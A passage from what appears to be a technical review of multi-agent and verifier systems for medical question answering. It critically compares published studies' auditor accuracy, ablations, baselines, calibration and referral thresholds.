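Both systems start another round only if their doctors disagree, so just 310 of the 4,802 discussions reached a second synthesis. This makes higher rates of neglected contradictions and suppressed minority views almost inevitable in later syntheses, because both failures require disagreement. The auditor also reads the whole discussion, so an objection left unanswered in round one can count against every later synthesis.

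Authority bias doesn't require disagreement, so its rise is more informative. The mix of questions and models doesn't explain the rise. Image questions made up about half of the syntheses in every round, and if the first round had had the second round's mix of models and question types, its rate of authority bias would have been about 37%, still far below the second round's 63%. The rate also rose within MedAgents, from 42.4% in the first round to 69.6% in the second and 72.1% in the third. The overall increase from the second round to the third is small enough to be due to chance.

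The remaining explanation is that discussions reach later rounds because the questions are harder. About 9% of discussions on MedXpertQA had a second synthesis, compared with 3.5% on MedQA, where the models were much more accurate. Difficulty can also vary within a dataset. If a scan is hard to read, the synthesizing agent may rely on the radiologist's word from the start.

The apparent rise in authority bias from 35% to 63% could simply reflect which discussions continued to round two. Suppose the auditor had already flagged authority bias in 196 of those 310 discussions in round one, the same number as in round two. The rate in the other 4,492 would then be 33.4%, and the overall first-round rate would still be 35.3%. Zhu and colleagues don't report a comparison of the same discussions in both rounds, which would show whether the rate changed.

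The audit compares the same cases across rounds for self-contradiction. In one case, a ColaCare team running on GPT-5.2 considered whether there is any evidence that results of major cancer surgery are worse in July, when new doctors start work. After adjustment, the study found an increase only in blood-related complications. In round one, the agent in charge answered "yes" based on this finding. In round two, it cited the same finding and answered "maybe". The reference answer was "no". Such reversals occurred in 33 of 70 ColaCare cases with a second round, 64 of 240 MedAgents cases and only 4 of 235 MAC cases. These cases are probably harder than average, so the rates may not apply to ordinary ones, but the reversals show that another round can change a conclusion without adding evidence.

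### How many failures the auditor catches

All these rates depend on the judgement of the auditor, Gemini 3 Flash. To test it, Zhu and colleagues drew 20 flagged and 20 unflagged steps for each of the ten failures. Three clinicians judged each step without seeing the auditor's verdict, and the majority view counted as correct. The clinicians confirmed 152 of the 200 flagged steps and found failures in six of the 200 unflagged steps.

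The sample suggests that about 76% of the auditor's flags are correct and that about 3% of unflagged steps contain a failure. Zhu and colleagues also report an average sensitivity of 0.965, which would mean that the auditor catches 96.5% of failures, but only if it flags half of all steps, as in the sample.

Suppose the auditor flags 5% of 1,000 steps. Of the 50 flagged steps, 38 contain a real failure. Of the 950 unflagged steps, 3% contain one, which adds about 28 missed failures. The auditor then catches 38 of about 66 failures, or roughly 57%. In general,

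sensitivity = f × c / (f × c + (1 − f) × m),

where f is the share of steps that the auditor flags, c is the share of flags that clinicians confirm, and m is the share of unflagged steps that contain a failure. The table applies this to individual failures. Where the clinicians found no missed failures, the lower figure assumes a miss rate of 14%, about the highest that is compatible with finding none in 20 steps.

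| Failure | Steps flagged | Flags confirmed, of 20 | Failures missed, of 20 | Reported sensitivity | Sensitivity at the actual rate of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported observation | 10.4% | 13 | 2 | 86.7% | 43% |
| Repetition | 86.9% | 17 | 2 | 89.5% | 98% |
| Unresolved conflict | 8.4% | 14 | 0 | 100% | 32–100% |
| Authority bias | 27.0% | 13 | 0 | 100% | 63–100% |
| Neglected contradiction | 4.7% | 17 | 1 | 94.4% | 46% |
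| Suppressed minority | 4.7% | 14 | 0 | 100% | 20–100% |

The estimates without a range are also very uncertain, because each depends on one or two missed failures. For rare failures, clinicians would need to review several hundred unflagged steps, rather than 20, to show whether the auditor misses 1% or 5%.

The auditor's mistakes can make the published rates too high or too low. If the auditor missed no authority bias and only 65% of its flags were right, about 18% of the steps would show authority bias instead of 27%. For unsupported observations, the same calculation raises the share of steps from 10.4% to about 16%. These corrections apply to individual steps and don't carry over directly to whole cases.

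The clinicians agreed least on the failures that occur when an agent combines the opinions. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.41 for neglected contradictions, 0.48 for authority bias and 0.50 for suppressed minority opinions, compared with 0.61 to 0.76 for the other failures. They also saw the right answer to each question, which may have made them more likely to find fault with discussions that reached a wrong answer.

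Gemini 3 Flash was also one of the models under audit, so it may have overlooked mistakes that it would make itself. On image questions, it flagged unsupported observations in 15.1% of cases with GPT-5.2 teams and 8.4% with Gemini teams. Working alone, the two models were almost equally accurate on these questions (81.3% for GPT-5.2 and 81.7% for Gemini). GPT-5.2 may describe images less accurately, but an auditor that was lenient toward Gemini teams would produce the same gap. The gap did not appear on text questions.

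Shared mistakes matter most for suppressed minorities, because the auditor must decide which side was right. It is instructed to use the question, the image and the discussion, with no mention of an answer key. Yet Gemini 3 Flash alone answered only 66% of the MedXpertQA questions and 69% of the VQA-RAD questions correctly. If it makes the same mistake as the majority, it will conclude that the system was right to reject the minority. Zhu and colleagues could avoid this problem by using the answer key to count the cases in which a minority chose the right option and the system did not. Other researchers could do the same with the published logs.

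## Whether verifiers improve medical answers

A flawed discussion can still produce better answers than one model working alone. A fair test would compare the discussion with a majority vote, the simplest way to use extra model calls. Both should run on the same model, or the result may only show that one model is better than another. Both should have the same evidence, since a team that can search the web may do better because of the search. They should also use the same amount of computation, so if the discussion makes 30 model calls, the vote should get 30 too. None of the medical studies below meets all four conditions, and they miss different ones.

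### MedCollab with and without its auditing step

Zhan and colleagues compared MedCollab with GPT-4o answering alone and with three other multi-agent systems, MedLA, Clinical Agent and MEDDxAgent. They ran every system on GPT-4o and used two tests. ClinicalBench has 1,500 cases in English and Chinese, and the other test has 983 cases from MIMIC-IV, a collection of records from a Boston hospital. The table shows how often each system got the main diagnosis right.

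| System | ClinicalBench | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 65.5% | 53.4% |
| MEDDxAgent | 36.9% | 31.8% |
| MedLA | 63.4% | 49.6% |
| Clinical Agent | 68.7% | 51.6% |
| MedCollab | 76.9% | 57.7% |
| MedCollab without auditing | 49.7% | 41.5% |
| MedCollab without disease chains | 52.9% | 40.2% |

MedCollab beat GPT-4o by 11.4 points on ClinicalBench and 4.3 points on MIMIC-IV. The ClinicalBench gain is far too large to be chance, but the MIMIC-IV gain is close to what chance could produce with 983 cases, and Zhan and colleagues report no significance test. The other three systems mostly did worse than GPT-4o alone, though the researchers had to adapt two of them to the task, which may have lowered their scores.

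The comparison keeps the model constant. Zhan and colleagues say that all methods had the same access to evidence where applicable, but they don't say whether GPT-4o alone could search PubMed as MedCollab's specialists do. The methods certainly used unequal amounts of computation, since five specialists discussing a case for four rounds need 20 calls before the verifier rates anything. A vote over 20 or 30 GPT-4o answers might close part of the gap, but the study has no voting baseline.

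Removing MedCollab's auditing step lowers its accuracy on ClinicalBench by 27.2 points, and removing its disease chains lowers it by 24.0 points. Together, these losses are more than four times MedCollab's advantage over GPT-4o, so they can't both measure what a component adds to the model.

Removing a component shows how much the rest of the pipeline depends on it. The later stages are designed to receive a filtered list of diagnoses and weights that favour the better-scoring specialists. Without the audit, they presumably receive everything the specialists propose, and the pipeline scores 15.8 points lower than GPT-4o alone. Much of the verifier's benefit therefore comes from offsetting harm that the pipeline itself causes.

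The study includes neither of two tests that could show what the verifier adds. One would add the verifier to a plain vote among GPT-4o answers. The other would keep the pipeline but replace the verifier's scores with a simpler measure, such as the number of specialists who propose each diagnosis.

MedCollab's evaluation also measures whether the medical facts in a report match the reference, which is closer to what the verifier is supposed to protect. MedCollab scored 36.7 on ClinicalBench and 37.8 on MIMIC-IV, about four points above GPT-4o on each. But single models working alone scored higher on both benchmarks, with Gemini 3 Flash at 37.2 on ClinicalBench and Baichuan4-Turbo at 39.7 on MIMIC-IV.

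### Models that mark one another's answers

*Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (Zhan, Zhou and Zhang, 2026), by a different team from MedCollab's, compares its system with a vote. Five small open models each answer a question and explain their reasoning. Each model then marks all five responses, including its own, from 0 to 5. The marking scheme gives 4 or 5 to a right answer with sound reasoning, 3 to a right answer with minor flaws, and at most 2 to a wrong answer. The response with the highest combined mark supplies the final answer.

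The test used 1,273 questions from MedQA, 244 from HeadQA, a set of Spanish healthcare exams, and 500 from PubMedQA.

| Method | HeadQA | MedQA | PubMedQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B, the best single model | 83.6% | 79.0% | 70.6% | 77.7% |
| Vote among all five | 81.1% | 71.9% | 73.2% | 75.4% |
| Best vote (three models) | 84.4% | 78.3% | 73.6% | 78.8% |
| Peer review among all five | 85.2% | 81.7% | 77.4% | 81.4% |
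| Best peer review (four models) | 85.7% | 82.7% | 77.6% | 82.0% |

The researchers tried all 26 groups of two to five models and picked the best ones by their scores on the test questions, which inflates the winners' scores. The five-model results avoid this problem because only one group contains all five. In that group, peer review beat the vote by 6.0 points and beat GPT-oss by 3.7.

However, the vote was a weak baseline. It weighted GPT-oss and DeepSeek-LLM-7B equally, even though DeepSeek-LLM-7B was right only 43.7% of the time. The published scores for two-model votes also look wrong. The researchers say they broke ties in favour of the first answer, so a two-model vote should always return the first model's answer. Yet Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-oss scored 75.4% and 70.6% on PubMedQA alone, and their vote scored 67.2%.

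Peer review also uses 30 calls per question, five to answer and 25 to mark, while the vote uses five. Marking takes less time than answering, so peer review uses less than six times as much compute as the vote, but nobody tested a vote over more answers.

The paper's evidence that the marks are correct is that models with higher average marks were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.91 across the five models. This shows that the reviewers could tell a strong model from a weak one, but not that they could tell one model's right answers from its wrong ones.

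Phi-4's reviewers must have marked some of its wrong answers as right. Phi-4 was right 76.2% of the time, so if they had given 5 to every right answer and 2 to every wrong one, its average mark would have been 4.3, but it was 4.4.

Letting models mark their own answers made little difference in groups that included GPT-oss. In four groups without it, excluding these self-assigned marks lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 3.2 points. All four groups included Phi-4, by far their best member, so the high marks it gave its own answers may have helped the groups choose correctly. Changing the wording of the marking instructions hardly mattered. Zhan, Zhou and Zhang acknowledge that the models may have been trained on the test questions.

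### An auditor for withdrawn drugs

A verifier has a narrower job in drug safety, because regulators publish which drugs they have withdrawn. For *Trust but Verify*, Osama, Amjad and colleagues (2026) wrote 103 multiple-choice questions in which the answer that best fits the patient is a drug that regulators have withdrawn, banned or given a black box warning. One example is rofecoxib, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because of its risks to the heart.

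One agent picks a treatment, another extracts the drug and the condition from its answer, and an auditor searches the web for bans and safety alerts. If the auditor objects, the first agent tries again, up to three times. If the auditor still objects, the first agent declines to recommend anything. All the agents in a team run on the same model.

| Model | Picked the unsafe drug, alone | Picked the unsafe drug, audited | Any definite answer, alone | Any definite answer, audited |
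|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 97.1% | 34.0% | 99.0% | 37.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 92.2% | 31.1% | 98.1% | 38.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 76.7% | 31.1% | 94.2% | 40.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 79.6% | 28.2% | 90.3% | 35.9% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 84.5% | 26.2% | 99.0% | 35.9% |

The audit stopped most of the unsafe recommendations, but the final answers to roughly three in ten questions still recommended the unsafe drug, even though the auditor had live search results and instructions to look for this problem. Some failures may be technical, since 14% to 26% of the agents' calls produced no usable output.

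This isn't a fair test of auditing, because only the audited team could search the web. The model working alone was also told to explain why the correct option was correct, which implies that one of the options was. The gain may come from the search, permission to refuse, or the auditor's judgement. Osama and colleagues show commercial models with web access, including ChatGPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, still choosing withdrawn drugs, but they give only a few example conversations.

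The study also can't detect false rejections. Its main safety measure counts every definite answer as an error, even when the model picks a drug other than the unsafe one. A system that refused all 103 questions would get a perfect score. The test set has no ordinary questions with a safe answer, where a refusal would be a mistake. Some refusals that the measure counts as correct may also be mistakes, because a drug with a black box warning can stay on the market and is sometimes the right choice.

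### Looking for evidence against a diagnosis

An auditor of medical images has to find its evidence in the image, because it has no reference to consult, such as a list of withdrawn drugs. In *Dialectic-Med* (Lu and Su, 2026), a proponent suggests a diagnosis and an opponent looks for signs that would contradict it. In the paper's example, the proponent sees pneumonia on a chest X-ray. The opponent points to a raised diaphragm, which suggests that part of the lung has collapsed. A mediator weighs the challenge, and the proponent revises its diagnosis.

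A separate image module helps the opponent find contradictory signs by measuring how well each region of the image matches a description of the sign. The table shows how many points the system added to each model's accuracy on three sets of image questions.

| Model | VQA-RAD | PathVQA | MIMIC-CXR-VQA | Tokens used, relative to the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +7.9 | +5.8 | +8.9 | 3.1 times |
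| Qwen3-VL-32B | +5.7 | +5.1 | +8.8 | 3.3 times |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +3.8 | +4.3 | +6.0 | 3.5 times |
| GPT-4o | +4.0 | +3.5 | +7.4 | 3.8 times |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +4.5 | +4.2 | +8.4 | 3.6 times |
| GPT-5.1 | +4.1 | +3.4 | +8.2 | 3.8 times |

All 18 differences are positive, which is better evidence than a single comparison. The extra computation is modest, so a vote over four answers would have been a fair baseline that takes little computation, but the study doesn't include one. The largest gains come from MIMIC-CXR-VQA, which the researchers had filtered for cases with conflicting evidence, the kind their system is designed for.

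The image module contributed more to accuracy than the debate did. With GPT-4o, the full system scored 72.5% on MIMIC-CXR-VQA, compared with 67.0% without an opponent and 63.2% with an opponent that argued only in words and couldn't point to anything in the image. Part of the module's benefit comes from extra training that the model alone didn't get, and without that training accuracy was 69.9%.

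In these experiments, however, the single-agent baseline on MIMIC-CXR-VQA is 60.5%, while GPT-4o's baseline in the main results is 65.0%. Measured from the lower baseline, the gain is 12 points instead of 7.4.

The strength of a challenge is also a doubtful measure of whether the opponent has found anything. The module divides a fixed total of attention among the regions of the image, so one region always gets the largest share, even if the sign isn't there. A high score means only that the match is concentrated in a few places. Accuracy fell to 68.4% when the researchers let weak challenges through and to 66.1% when they blocked all but the strongest.

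The explanations did improve. GPT-4o alone described a finding that wasn't in the image in 18.4% of its sentences, while the full system did so in 10.7%. Three radiologists rated the full system's explanations 4.33 out of 5 for faithfulness to the image and GPT-4o's explanations 3.42. They rated the finished explanations, so it is still unknown how often the opponent's challenges were right.

### Debating errors in clinical notes

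Maiga, Shah and Yilmaz (2025), in *Error Detection in Medical Note through Multi Agent Debate*, report 78.8% accuracy at detecting errors in clinical notes, well above single agents and earlier multi-agent systems. Their agents draw on different sources, the Mayo Clinic and WebMD, and debate whether a note contains an error. A judge then decides based on the quality of their medical reasoning. It also receives feedback on each agent's past performance, so it can learn when to trust each one.

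BLUEmed later used the same two sources and reached 69.1% accuracy. It instructs its judge to pick the agent with the "more convincing case", which may reward persuasion. The two accuracies come from separate experiments, so the feedback may not have caused the gap between them.

Such feedback requires notes whose errors someone has already identified. A fair comparison would give a single agent the same feedback and both sources. The 78.8% figure also combines missed errors and false alarms.

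### Six systems against the models they run on

In each of these studies, the researchers tested a system they had designed. Zhu and colleagues used the questions from their audit to compare six published systems with the model each ran on. Other teams designed five of the systems, and some of Zhu's group had helped design the sixth, ColaCare. Each figure in the table combines results from three sets of 100 questions, except that GLM-4.6V answered only 295 questions in total.

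| Model and questions | Alone | ColaCare | HealthcareAgent | MAC | MDAgents | MedAgents | ReConcile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, text | 65.7% | 69.0% | 61.7% | 64.3% | 65.3% | 67.7% | 64.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, text | 79.3% | 80.3% | 79.7% | 80.7% | 80.7% | 81.7% | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.2, text | 72.3% | 71.0% | 68.7% | 71.3% | 70.3% | 71.3% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, text | 58.0% | 59.3% | 49.7% | 58.0% | 57.7% | 57.7% | 61.3% |
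| Gemini 3 Flash, images | 81.7% | 84.0% | 81.0% | 83.0% | 82.7% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| GLM-4.6V, images | 83.1% | 77.6% | 74.6% | 82.4% | 82.4% | 78.0% | 80.7% |
| GPT-5.2, images | 81.3% | 80.7% | 78.0% | 81.3% | 80.3% | 80.7% | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 68.3% | 72.3% | 68.3% | 73.7% | 73.0% | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| All questions | 73.7% | 74.3% | 70.2% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 73.3% | 73.6% |

Counting each question set separately gives 144 comparisons. The team was more accurate than the models alone in 57 of them, equally accurate in 17 and less accurate in 70. Most of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but over all the questions, no system was more than 0.6 points better than the models alone.

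The teams usually had more computation than the model alone, so a lack of computation can't explain why they did no better. Zhu and colleagues observe that many teams lost accuracy when the model was already strong. But the model's strength doesn't fully explain the losses, because teams running on Gemini 3 Flash usually gained accuracy and those on GPT-5.2 usually lost it, although the two models were about equally accurate on images.

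HealthcareAgent, whose reviewers come closest to dedicated verifiers, did worst, with lower accuracy than the model alone in 18 of 24 comparisons. The reviews may not be the cause, because HealthcareAgent also differs from the other systems in other ways.

### Knowing when to refer a case

A verifier that doesn't improve the answers could still be useful if its scores showed which answers a clinician should check. The scores would need to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Good calibration, meaning that answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time, doesn't guarantee this.

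Martinez (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning with Consistency Verification Improves Uncertainty Calibration in Medical MCQA*, shows the difference. Four specialist agents, all running on Qwen2.5-7B, answer a question and state their confidence. The model then writes four factual questions about each specialist's explanation and answers them twice, once without seeing the explanation and once with it. If the two sets of answers differ, the specialist loses confidence in proportion:

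score = stated confidence × (1 − share of the answers that differ)

A specialist with a confidence of 0.9 and one mismatch in four gets a score of 0.675. The system adds up the scores for each option and picks the option with the highest total. The table shows results on two sets of 250 questions, chosen mostly because the specialists disagreed about them. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

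| Version | MedQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | MedMCQA: accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One specialist | 54.4% | 0.355 | 0.574 | 42.8% | 0.469 | 0.536 |
| One specialist, verified | 54.4% | 0.178 | 0.556 | 42.8% | 0.271 | 0.503 |
| Four specialists | 57.2% | 0.336 | 0.587 | 46.8% | 0.433 | 0.562 |
| Four specialists, verified | 59.2% | 0.091 | 0.630 | 44.0% | 0.176 | 0.594 |

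Calibration improved greatly, mostly because verification lowered the average confidence from about 0.9 to 0.57, close to the actual accuracy. Giving every MedQA answer the same confidence of 0.59 would have nearly eliminated calibration error but would have been useless for choosing which cases to refer.

An AUROC of 0.630 is still low, and Martinez did not test a threshold for referral. If the scores of right and wrong answers followed two bell curves of equal width, keeping the more confident half of the answers would raise accuracy only from 59% to about 68%.

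On MedMCQA, adding verification to the four specialists lowered accuracy by 2.8 points, a difference of only seven questions. The method rewards a specialist that is consistently wrong, which is more likely on questions that test factual recall. The full system makes about 16 times as many calls as one specialist.

Agreement between repeated diagnoses, a simpler signal, did much better in Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues (2026), *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*. Their agent runs on a hospital's own computers, questions a simulated patient, orders tests and gives a diagnosis. They ran it five times on each of 551 emergency cases involving seven diseases and measured how similar the five diagnoses were. This consistency had an AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.792 for a count of hedging words in the model's reasoning and 0.747 for the probability the model assigned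 to its own words.

The agent then kept the cases above a threshold and referred the rest.

| Cases and rule | Share answered | Accuracy of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency cases, consistency of at least 0.90, three runs | 51.7% | 97.5% |
| The same, five runs | 49.4% | 98.9% |
| The same, ten runs | 46.3% | 99.6% |
| Emergency cases, word probability of at least 0.98 | 22.5% | 97.6% |
| VivaBench, consistency of at least 0.85, five runs | 32.0% | 89.9% |

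With five runs, the agent could answer about half of the emergency cases with an error rate of 1.1%. That is three errors in 272 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 3.2%. On VivaBench, a much harder collection of 990 published case reports from ten specialties, the agent could answer a third of the cases, and one answer in ten was wrong. The right threshold also depends on the model, its settings and the program that compares the diagnoses, so a hospital would have to set its own.

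This signal involves no verifier, only an agent repeating its work, much as in a majority vote. But an agent can repeat its mistakes. In one VivaBench case, it kept diagnosing multiple myeloma in a patient whose high calcium came from an overactive parathyroid gland. Overall accuracy was 87.1% with an added critic, running on MedGemma, that could challenge the diagnosis, compared with 88.4% without it.

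Clinicians would have received the other 279 emergency cases, of which the agent had diagnosed 230 correctly and 49 wrongly. They can learn from a low consistency score that a case needs attention, but not what to look for. The referral was only simulated, so the study can't show how many of the 49 errors clinicians would have caught, or how many of the 230 correct diagnoses they would have changed.

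*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026) describes an auditor that gives a more specific warning. It checks treatment proposals for tumour boards, the meetings at which specialists plan cancer care. It lists missing information, uses fixed rules to decide whether a person must review the proposal, and gives a short reason. If a clinician learns that nobody recorded the patient's earlier treatment, they know what to do next. MedCollab, Dialectic-Med and the peer-review system always give an answer, and none has a rule for handing a case to a clinician.

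### What exam questions leave out

Doctors have to find out what is wrong by asking, examining and ordering tests, and may have to act before the results arrive, whereas an exam question supplies the relevant findings and guarantees that one option is right. Zhang, Wölflein and colleagues tested the effect of making some of this information unreliable by withholding the history from the simulated patient, which then made up its answers. Accuracy fell from 90.6% to 70.2%, and consistency also fell. For pneumonia, however, the model's word probabilities rose and its language became more certain.

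Patients can also have several diseases at once, while most benchmarks accept only one diagnosis. In one of the emergency cases, the agent diagnosed acute pancreatitis and the answer key listed gallbladder inflammation, but the patient's full record included both. Scoring by the key would count a verifier's acceptance of the agent's answer as a false acceptance, even though the diagnosis was in the record.

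The right answer can also depend on when someone asks. In some VivaBench cases, doctors reached the final diagnosis only after days of investigation. One patient appeared to be having a heart attack but turned out to have Takotsubo syndrome, a temporary weakening of the heart. The agent answered "heart attack" and was marked wrong, but a doctor seeing that patient for the first time should treat the case as a heart attack until tests show otherwise.

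Exam scores also count all mistakes equally. In a clinic, overlooking a blood clot in the lung can kill the patient, while suspecting one that isn't there usually leads to an unnecessary scan. A verifier that rejects a few more correct warnings about clots than another could therefore be more dangerous and still score higher, if it does better on questions where mistakes do little harm.
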